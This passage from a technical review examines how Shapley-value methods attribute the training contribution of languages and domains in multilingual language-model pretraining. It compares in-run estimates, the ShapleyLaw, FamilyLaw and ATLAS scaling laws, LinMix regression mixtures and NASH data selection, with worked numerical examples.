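Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a version for Adam in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. They treat the running averages from before the step as fixed, approximate the division by √v with a straight line, and drop the terms that contain higher powers of the gradient. This leaves the familiar dot product, with each parameter's gradient divided by √v, plus a term for the momentum from earlier batches. The correlation between the scores and the real effect of one-step Adam updates was above 0.99 for the Adam version, before the simplifications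 that make it fast, and 0.84 for the SGD formula. Training with the fast version ran at about 95% of normal speed. The fast version's correlation with the full version was 0.98, though only 0.75 in the first ten steps.

Their broader claim, that the value of data depends on the optimizer, has weaker evidence. Shapley values from retraining with SGD and with Adam had a correlation of only 0.06. But Wang and Jia's Shapley rankings hardly agreed even when only the random seed changed, so noise may explain much of the disagreement. Results also conflict on how much using the SGD formula hurts the estimates in practice. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 run, that formula ranked the original of a paraphrased text first among about 320,000 training texts. In Ding and colleagues' test with a smaller model, the SGD formula ranked the original around 150th out of 1,000, and the Adam version ranked it around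 7th.

The leftover momentum term is the same for every text in the batch, so it doesn't affect rankings, but it is a problem when dividing a gain. If each of ten languages received the whole term, the shares would count it ten times. With so few languages, a team could keep a separate running average of the gradient for each one. These averages add up to m, so each language would get credit for its earlier gradients when they take effect, and the shares would add up to the first-order effect of the real step. Storing the averages takes as much memory as one extra copy of the parameters per language, which is feasible for a 50-million-parameter model.

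### One run against 127

Cao and colleagues compared in-run values from one model with exact values from 127 models, for seven languages and at the same small size as in their game. Over the whole table of values, the cosine similarity was 0.958 and the Pearson correlation was 0.939.

The high correlation of 0.939 is computed partly from each language's value for itself, which is easy to get right because French text obviously helps most with French. Suppose these self-values are all 1 unit above the average of the other values, which have a standard deviation of 0.2. An overall correlation of 0.939 would then correspond to only 0.72 among the values between different languages, which measure transfer. When comparing two model sizes, Cao and colleagues also reported the correlation without the self-values, but they don't report it here.

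They then fitted their scaling law once with each set of values. The fitting errors were:

| Target | Exact values | In-run values |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| English | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| French | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Spanish | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Japanese | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Korean | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| Chinese | 0.015 | 0.013 |

For five of the seven languages, the single run does about as well as 127 runs. The error more than doubles for French and Korean, though it stays small in absolute terms. The check cannot separate the possible causes, because the in-run values differ from the exact ones in three ways: they follow a single run, ignore curvature, and use the SGD formula on a model trained with Adam.

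The in-run values match the exact values much less closely in size than in pattern. Cao and colleagues also report the l1 distance for each target, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the exact and in-run values. It is 10.6 for German and Korean and 9.9 for French. These must be distances between raw values in nats, because seven normalized values between 0 and 1 could differ by at most 7 in total. The whole gain on a target is about 9 nats, so the average error in a language's share is about as large as the average share.

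Both results can be true because the Pearson correlation would be the same if every in-run value were multiplied by ten or increased by 2 nats. The in-run values probably add up to the wrong total. If their errors instead cancelled and left the total right, more than half of the credit would have to be with the wrong languages, which is hard to reconcile with the high correlation. There is also no reason to expect the SGD formula to give the right total, since it adds up the effects of steps that the model never took.

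The distance is also a poor indicator of the fit. German has the largest distance and no increase in fitting error, while French has a smaller distance and the largest increase. An error that shifts all the values for a target equally cancels out in the normalized values.

If the shares need to add up to the gain, the in-run estimates have to be corrected, and the right correction can't be chosen from their correlation with the exact values. In the Catalan example with the untrained baseline, the exact values are 2.41, 2.29 and, for Japanese, 2.08. If an in-run estimate gave 0.41, 0.29 and 0.08, the Pearson correlation would be 1 and the l1 distance would be 6. Scaling these estimates to sum to 6.78 gives Japanese 10% of the gain, while adding 2 nats to each gives it the correct 31%. When the suppliers divide €780,000, the Japanese corpus would receive €80,000 under the first correction and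 about €239,000 under the second. If the estimates had instead been a tenth of the exact values, scaling rather than adding would have given the correct shares.

The shares for each target should add up to the change in its loss over the run, so a team can at least detect the problem without extra training. To choose a correction, the team could compute exact values for three of the languages and compare them with in-run values from the model trained on all three.

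## Using the shares to choose a training mixture

A developer choosing a mixture for 100 billion training tokens wants to know how the loss would change if Finnish got 5% of them instead of 10%, preferably without training a model for every candidate mixture. Answering this does not require shares that add up to the gain. Cao and colleagues turned their Shapley values into a scaling law, ShapleyLaw, that predicts the change in loss.

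### From shares to a predicted loss

For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and mixture ratios p, the predicted loss on target language j is

$$\mathcal{L}_j=\Big(E_j+\frac{A_j}{N^{\alpha_j}}+\frac{B_j}{D^{\beta_j}}\Big)\,\Theta_j^{-\gamma_j},\qquad \Theta_j=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}}p_i\,\phi^{\text{norm}}_{i,j}$$

The bracket is the Chinchilla law (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which does not depend on the mixture. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. The mixture enters through Θ, the average of the normalized values, weighted by the mixture ratios. Cao and colleagues compute these values once, with 50-million-parameter models, and then, for each target, fit the six other parameters to the losses of trained models.

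In the Catalan example the normalized values are 1 for Spanish, 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.72 for Japanese, so equal shares give a Θ of 0.87. If γ were 0.1, the predicted loss would be 1.4% higher than with Spanish text alone. Each normalized value is the number of Spanish tokens that one token of that language counts for, so a Japanese token counts for 0.72 of a Spanish token, whatever else is in the mixture.

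Because Θ is a weighted average, it is largest when the whole budget goes to the language with the highest value. For a single target, the law therefore always predicts that training on one language is best, usually the target's own. It predicts that a mixture is best only when several targets share the token budget. In the Catalan table, the three languages together yield 0.78 nats and Spanish alone yields 0.60, a difference the law can't reproduce if both models train on the same number of tokens. This limitation matters less in Cao and colleagues' game, where the mixture includes the target's own text, which is hard to outperform.

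The main alternative to ShapleyLaw is a law that Cao and colleagues call FamilyLaw. It comes from *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024), a study of 23 languages that derived good mixture ratios from models with 85 million parameters and applied them to models with 1.2 billion. FamilyLaw replaces the Θ in ShapleyLaw's bracket with the total mixture ratio of the target's language family, so only tokens from that family count, and they all count fully. The family groupings are rough. The "Indic" group includes Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, which linguists class as Dravidian, and Chinese has a family to itself. FamilyLaw also doesn't determine how to divide a family's tokens among its members, so a separate rule does this based on corpus size.

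ATLAS, the law that Longpre and colleagues derived from 774 training experiments, keeps the Chinchilla formula and replaces D with an effective number of tokens:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=S(D_j)+\sum_i\tau_i\,S(D_i)+\tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}})$$

The sum covers the three languages that most often accompany the target in the training mixtures. Each has its own weight τ, which the fit initializes from the score in the 38-by-38 transfer grid and then adjusts. All remaining languages share one weight. The function S counts the first pass over a corpus in full and discounts later passes at a rate λ. If λ were 1, reading 12 billion Malay tokens twice would count as 19.6 billion, and further repetition could never raise the count above 24 billion.

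Longpre and colleagues tested the laws on mixtures left out of the fit. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 or less for predictions no better than always guessing the average loss. ATLAS scored 0.82 and FamilyLaw 0.70. ATLAS fell to 0.66 without the three separate transfer weights, so most of its advantage on new mixtures comes from treating individual languages separately.

ATLAS and ShapleyLaw make different predictions for very large amounts of training data. In ATLAS, the mixture affects only the data term, so its effect fades as D grows. In ShapleyLaw, it multiplies the whole loss, including the part that no amount of data removes, so the French loss of a model trained on 10% French text would be the same percentage above a French-only model's at ten trillion tokens as at 100 billion. This seems implausible for very large D. Cao and colleagues tested mixtures at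 50 or 100 billion tokens, which is too narrow a range to show which prediction is right.

### Normalization and the axioms

The normalized values satisfy only one of Shapley's four axioms, symmetry. Efficiency fails because the three Catalan values add up to 2.61 rather than to the gain of 0.78 nats. The null player axiom fails because a language that contributes nothing gets 0.66, nearly as much as Japanese. Linearity fails because the exponential of a sum is not the sum of exponentials. Suppose language A has raw values of 1 and 0 on two targets, and B has 0 and 1. If the targets are weighted equally, both languages have a raw value of 0.5, which normalizes to 1. Normalizing on each target first and then averaging gives each language 0.68 instead.

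The normalized values also depend on the unit of loss. Some teams measure loss in bits, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits. Converting the Catalan values to bits before applying the same exponential would lower Japanese from 0.72 to 0.62 and the language that contributes nothing from 0.66 to 0.55. Raising 2, instead of e, to the power of the difference would restore the original numbers. Refitting γ would also undo nearly all of the change in a mixture of only Spanish and Japanese, but less of it when the raw values are further apart.

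Besides citing the better predictions described earlier, Cao and colleagues reply in Appendix C.5 that the null player axiom still holds for the raw values, and that the normalization only puts different targets on a common scale. They also write that it preserves the "relative magnitudes" of the transfer effects. It does preserve the order of the raw values and the relative sizes of the differences between them, but not their ratios. For Catalan, the raw value of Spanish is five times that of Japanese, while its normalized value is only 1.4 times as large.

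The reply is reasonable for a law meant to predict. But normalization discards three of the axioms, and without them the theorem that singles out the Shapley value no longer favours it over any other transfer score that predicts equally well. That appendix compares only ways of rescaling Shapley values, and doesn't test them against alternatives such as Banzhaf values or the payoffs from training on each language alone.

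### How well the law predicts

Cao and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 1.46 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The mixtures included single languages, various groups of languages in equal shares, and the proportions found in Common Crawl, the web corpus FineWeb-2 and existing models' training data. On the runs left out of the fit, the normalized mean absolute error was 0.021 for Chinese, 0.010 for Spanish and 0.006 for Japanese, with R² of at least 0.99.

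Much of that R² reflects model size, which the Chinchilla bracket already accounts for. A harder test used 50 random mixtures, all for models with 243 million parameters. R² was 0.975 for Chinese, 0.942 for Spanish and 0.987 for Japanese, with errors of 0.008 or less. However, Cao and colleagues excluded mixtures in which any language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable. The test therefore shows little about the languages with the least text.

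They also trained four models with 3.2 billion parameters, more than twice the largest size in the fit. Across six target languages, the law's errors ranged from 0.004 for English to 0.018 for Korean, so the transfer values from very small models were useful at that size. They also removed every mixture containing one language, such as English, and predicted the loss on a mixture of that language with a relative, such as German. The errors were between 0.004 and 0.012 for the four languages they tried.

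The comparison with FamilyLaw used Chinese as the target. Cao and colleagues held Chinese at 5% of the tokens and raised Japanese from 55% to about 95% by reducing Spanish. ShapleyLaw fitted the Chinese losses with an R² of 0.931, while FamilyLaw's R² was 0 or less. FamilyLaw's prediction could not change in this test because neither Japanese nor Spanish belongs to the Chinese family. The result is strong evidence that transfer occurs between language families, at least when the two languages share a script and many words. But a law that fitted a weight for Japanese, as ATLAS does, could also have followed the losses, so the result does not support Shapley values in particular.

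### The mixtures that the law recommends

To choose a mixture, Cao and colleagues minimize the sum of the predicted losses over the ten target languages. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best mixture without getting stuck in a merely local one. They then trained a 243-million-parameter model on the recommended mixture and on eight alternatives, with 100 billion tokens each:

| Mixture | English share | Summed loss, ten languages (nats) | Per language, against equal shares |
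|---|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 26.0% | 24.108 | −0.033 |
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 24.440 | 0 |
| Square root of corpus size | 13.2% | 24.683 | +0.024 |
| FamilyLaw | 14.1% | 24.749 | +0.031 |
| DML | 1.5% | 25.330 | +0.089 |
| ATLAS | 1.5% | 25.353 | +0.091 |
| Common Crawl | 61.4% | 25.491 | +0.105 |
| ODM | 1.5% | 25.544 | +0.110 |
| FineWeb-2 | 80.6% | 27.133 | +0.269 |

DML and ODM are two general scaling laws for data mixtures. ShapleyLaw's mixture is the only one with a lower loss than equal shares. The gain of 0.033 nats per language raises the typical probability of the right token by about 3.4%. This is a small improvement given the fitting runs required, but the developer doesn't have to train the final model on more tokens.

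Cao and colleagues report one loss per mixture, so the size of the random variation is unknown. With the invented noise from earlier, a standard deviation of 0.02 nats per run, the summed gain of 0.332 would be 3.7 standard deviations if the errors were independent across the ten test languages, but only 1.2 if each run's error were the same for every language. ShapleyLaw's mixture also did best when they weighted each target by the inverse of its one-language loss (11.813 against 11.985 for equal shares).

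We can conclude little about ATLAS itself from its poor results, because the transfer weights behind its mixture were probably a bad fit to Cao and colleagues' data. The mixture gave English 1.5% of the tokens, although Longpre and colleagues found English to be among the most helpful sources for most targets.

French, Spanish and Standard Malay also got exactly 1.5% in ShapleyLaw's mixture. That is 1.5 billion of 100 billion tokens, and training became unstable below 1.5 billion, so the optimization seems to have imposed a minimum and would otherwise have given these three languages even less. French and Spanish presumably gain enough from English and German text to need little of their own.

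In an appendix, Cao and colleagues explain the ratios differently, using an approximate formula in which a language that helps many others needs fewer tokens. Their own objective implies that such a language should get more tokens, and that the languages it helps can manage with fewer. Take two languages with the same constants and γ = 1, where a token of A counts for half a token of B on target B, and B does nothing for A. The best mixture gives A 83% of the tokens, because its text helps on both targets. The approximate formula gives A 43%, which yields a higher predicted loss than equal shares. The published mixture gives English the largest share, so Cao and colleagues probably did not rely on this formula to compute it.

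Corpus size limits the recommendations at larger budgets. Korean's 10.3% share would be 103 billion tokens in a trillion-token run, but the Korean corpus has only 52 billion. Cao and colleagues suggest capping such a language at the text available and dividing the remainder proportionally among the others. A strict cap may be too cautious. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), whose experiments include multilingual mixtures, found that models tolerate much more repetition of scarce text when the rest of the mixture is plentiful general text. Its scaling law predicts the best mixture ratio, including repeats, from the size of the scarce corpus and the compute budget.

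The recommended mixture changes greatly when the goal is accuracy instead of loss. For HellaSwag in English, French, Spanish, German and Croatian, the law recommended 95.7% English, 4.0% Croatian and 0.1% of each of the others. Average accuracy was 0.356, against 0.355 with FineWeb-2's proportions (90.3% English) and 0.343 with equal shares. If each language's version has about 10,000 questions, as the English one does, the sampling error in each average is about 0.002, twice the difference between the recommended mixture and FineWeb-2's. If these runs also used 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million, far below the smallest amounts in the random mixtures that Cao and colleagues kept. These results suggest that a mostly English mixture does well on this average and that using the Shapley values adds no measurable improvement. Because the recommended mixture has so little French, a developer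 who wants a model that works in French would not choose it, even if its average were higher.

### Moving tokens at a fixed budget

A developer who already has a mixture wants to know what happens if some tokens move from one language to another. The difference between two languages' Shapley values averages the gain from replacing one with the other over the possible sets of other languages in the mixture. In the Catalan example, replacing Japanese with Spanish gains 0.48 nats if nothing else is in the mixture (0.60 against 0.12) and 0.18 if Portuguese is there too (0.72 against 0.54). The Shapley values of Spanish and Japanese differ by 0.33, the average of these two gains. A developer whose mixture already contains Portuguese would overestimate the benefit of the exchange by using 0.33 instead of 0.18.

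Cao and colleagues' values partly avoid this, because they generally come from one run on an equal mixture rather than from separate models for every coalition. A gap between two of these values reflects the two languages' effects in that mixture, so it should be a better guide for a developer whose mixture is close to equal than for one whose mixture is 80% English. However, the estimates match the pattern of the exact values better than their size.

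Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, estimate the effect of moving tokens directly. Their players are domains of web text, such as science, politics or software pages, and every model of a given size trains on the same number of tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Set a cap for each domain, about six times its natural share in their first experiments, so that the final training run never has to repeat text.
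2. Put the domains in a random order and fill each to its cap until the budget runs out. Then fill another mixture in the reverse order.
3. Train a small model on each mixture and score it on the target.
4. Fit a straight-line formula that predicts the score from the mixture ratios, with one coefficient per domain.

The random orders resemble permutation sampling for the Shapley value, but each order requires one model instead of one per player. Unlike the shares, the coefficients average to zero by Baniecki and colleagues' choice, so a positive coefficient means that the domain is worth more than the average domain. A domain whose text does nothing would usually get a negative coefficient, because it takes up tokens that better text could use. This is the fixed-budget case from earlier, where a useless language X had a value of −0.05.

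They also explain the connection to game theory. If each text adds a fixed amount to the score whatever else is in the training set, a text's Shapley value, Banzhaf value and regression coefficient are equal, and a domain's coefficient is the average value of its texts times the size of the run, plus a constant that is the same for every domain. When texts interact, these measures differ. A Banzhaf value then measures the effect of adding a text to a random training set, while the difference between two domain coefficients measures the effect of moving budget between the domains at a fixed size, which is what the developer needs to know.

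The method worked best with many domains. With 288 domains and a thousand small models of 60 million parameters, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen mixture reached 0.615 accuracy on HellaSwag, compared with 0.550 for the best competing regression method and 0.541 for the natural mixture. In a second setup, with 40 domains that included code and mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 44.4% of a set of short programming problems, compared with 30.4% for the best alternative. Baniecki and colleagues trained each final model once, and they compared their method with other regressions but not with Shapley values.

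The result with 24 domains is more relevant to ten languages. The straight-line rule put the whole budget into four domains, each at its cap, and HellaSwag accuracy was 0.543, the same as with the natural mixture. Baniecki and colleagues then assumed diminishing returns, replacing each mixture ratio with its logarithm when they chose the final mixture, and accuracy rose to 0.568. The choice between the straight line and the logarithm mattered more with 24 players than with 288, where the logarithm lowered accuracy slightly.

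No one seems to have tried this on languages, but it would take little compute. A regression for ten languages has ten coefficients per target, and Cao and colleagues have already trained 50 random mixtures to fit their law. Fitting the coefficients to those runs would show whether the Shapley values improve predictions over using the runs alone.

### Choosing which languages to include

Some teams only need to choose which languages to include, and an obvious method is to keep those with the highest Shapley values. In Parvez and Chang's tagging experiments, this method improved accuracy by less than half a point on average over keeping every source language. Shapley values have had mixed results for selecting individual training examples, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) investigates why.

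Without assumptions about the payoffs, no method that uses only the Shapley values can be guaranteed to beat a coin toss at picking the better of two coalitions. Ten languages have 1,023 payoffs but only ten shares, so many different payoff tables produce the same shares. The same limit applies to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

Their example carries over to languages. Suppose a test set has three equal parts. In the first case, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese each teach the model a different part. In the second, Spanish and Portuguese both teach the first two parts and Japanese teaches the third. Each language has a Shapley value of one third in both cases. In the first case, any two languages cover two thirds of the test. In the second, Spanish and Portuguese still cover two thirds, but Spanish and Japanese cover all of it. The same problem arises in the earlier example where Portuguese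 is a perfect substitute for Spanish. Spanish and Portuguese have the two highest values but together yield 0.60 nats, while Spanish and Japanese yield 0.66.

Wang and colleagues also show that picking the players with the highest values is optimal at every size when the payoff depends only on a sum of fixed weights, one per player, and rises with that sum. ShapleyLaw assumes something very close to this. For a single target and equal shares of k languages, its predicted loss depends only on the sum of their normalized values, so under the law the k languages with the highest values are always the best choice. This needs to be tested on real languages, and the law would be expected to fail for languages that are close substitutes.

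In their experiments with logistic regression, training examples with high Shapley values did about as well as random ones when the data was clean. When the experimenters flipped many of the labels, the high-value examples did about as well as the best of 50,000 random subsets. Bad labels hurt performance in nearly every coalition, so averaging over coalitions makes them easy to detect.

The most direct reply is Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*. They trace the failures to scoring each training example with one number for the whole test set. Their method, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value for each test item, which needs no extra training because each trained model has to answer every item anyway. For a candidate set M, it adds up the values on each item, applies a function with diminishing returns, and then sums over the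 items:

$$\max_{M}\ \sum_{v}\Big(-e^{-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(u_v)}\Big)$$

Here φ_i(u_v) is the Shapley value of example i for item v, and λ sets how quickly the returns diminish. A greedy search builds M one example at a time.

This resolves the three-part example. In the second case, Spanish and Portuguese each have a value of ½ on each of the first two parts, and Japanese has a value of 1 on the third. Spanish and Portuguese together score 1, 1 and 0 on the three parts, while Spanish and Japanese score ½, ½ and 1. Both pairs total 2, but applying any function with diminishing returns to each part's score before adding gives the second pair a higher total. With square roots, the totals are 2 and 2.41.

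Tian and colleagues report that NASH beat both random selection and plain Shapley selection at every size they tried. They tested it with logistic regression on three datasets and by fine-tuning language models as large as Llama-2-7B. The advantage remained after they added label noise. The experiments selected single training examples, mostly for classification, so they do not directly show that NASH would choose languages well.

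ShapleyLaw already has part of this structure. It adds up values separately for each target language and applies a function with diminishing returns to each total before summing over targets, so it is less vulnerable to the coin-toss result than a ranking of languages by total value. The problem remains within each target language, but a team could reduce it by computing separate shares for, for example, the news and forum parts of the Catalan test text.

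NASH's main assumption, that a given training example either never hurts or never helps on a given test item, would also be harder to justify for languages. A language can both help and hurt, as Japanese does in the version of the Catalan example with interference.
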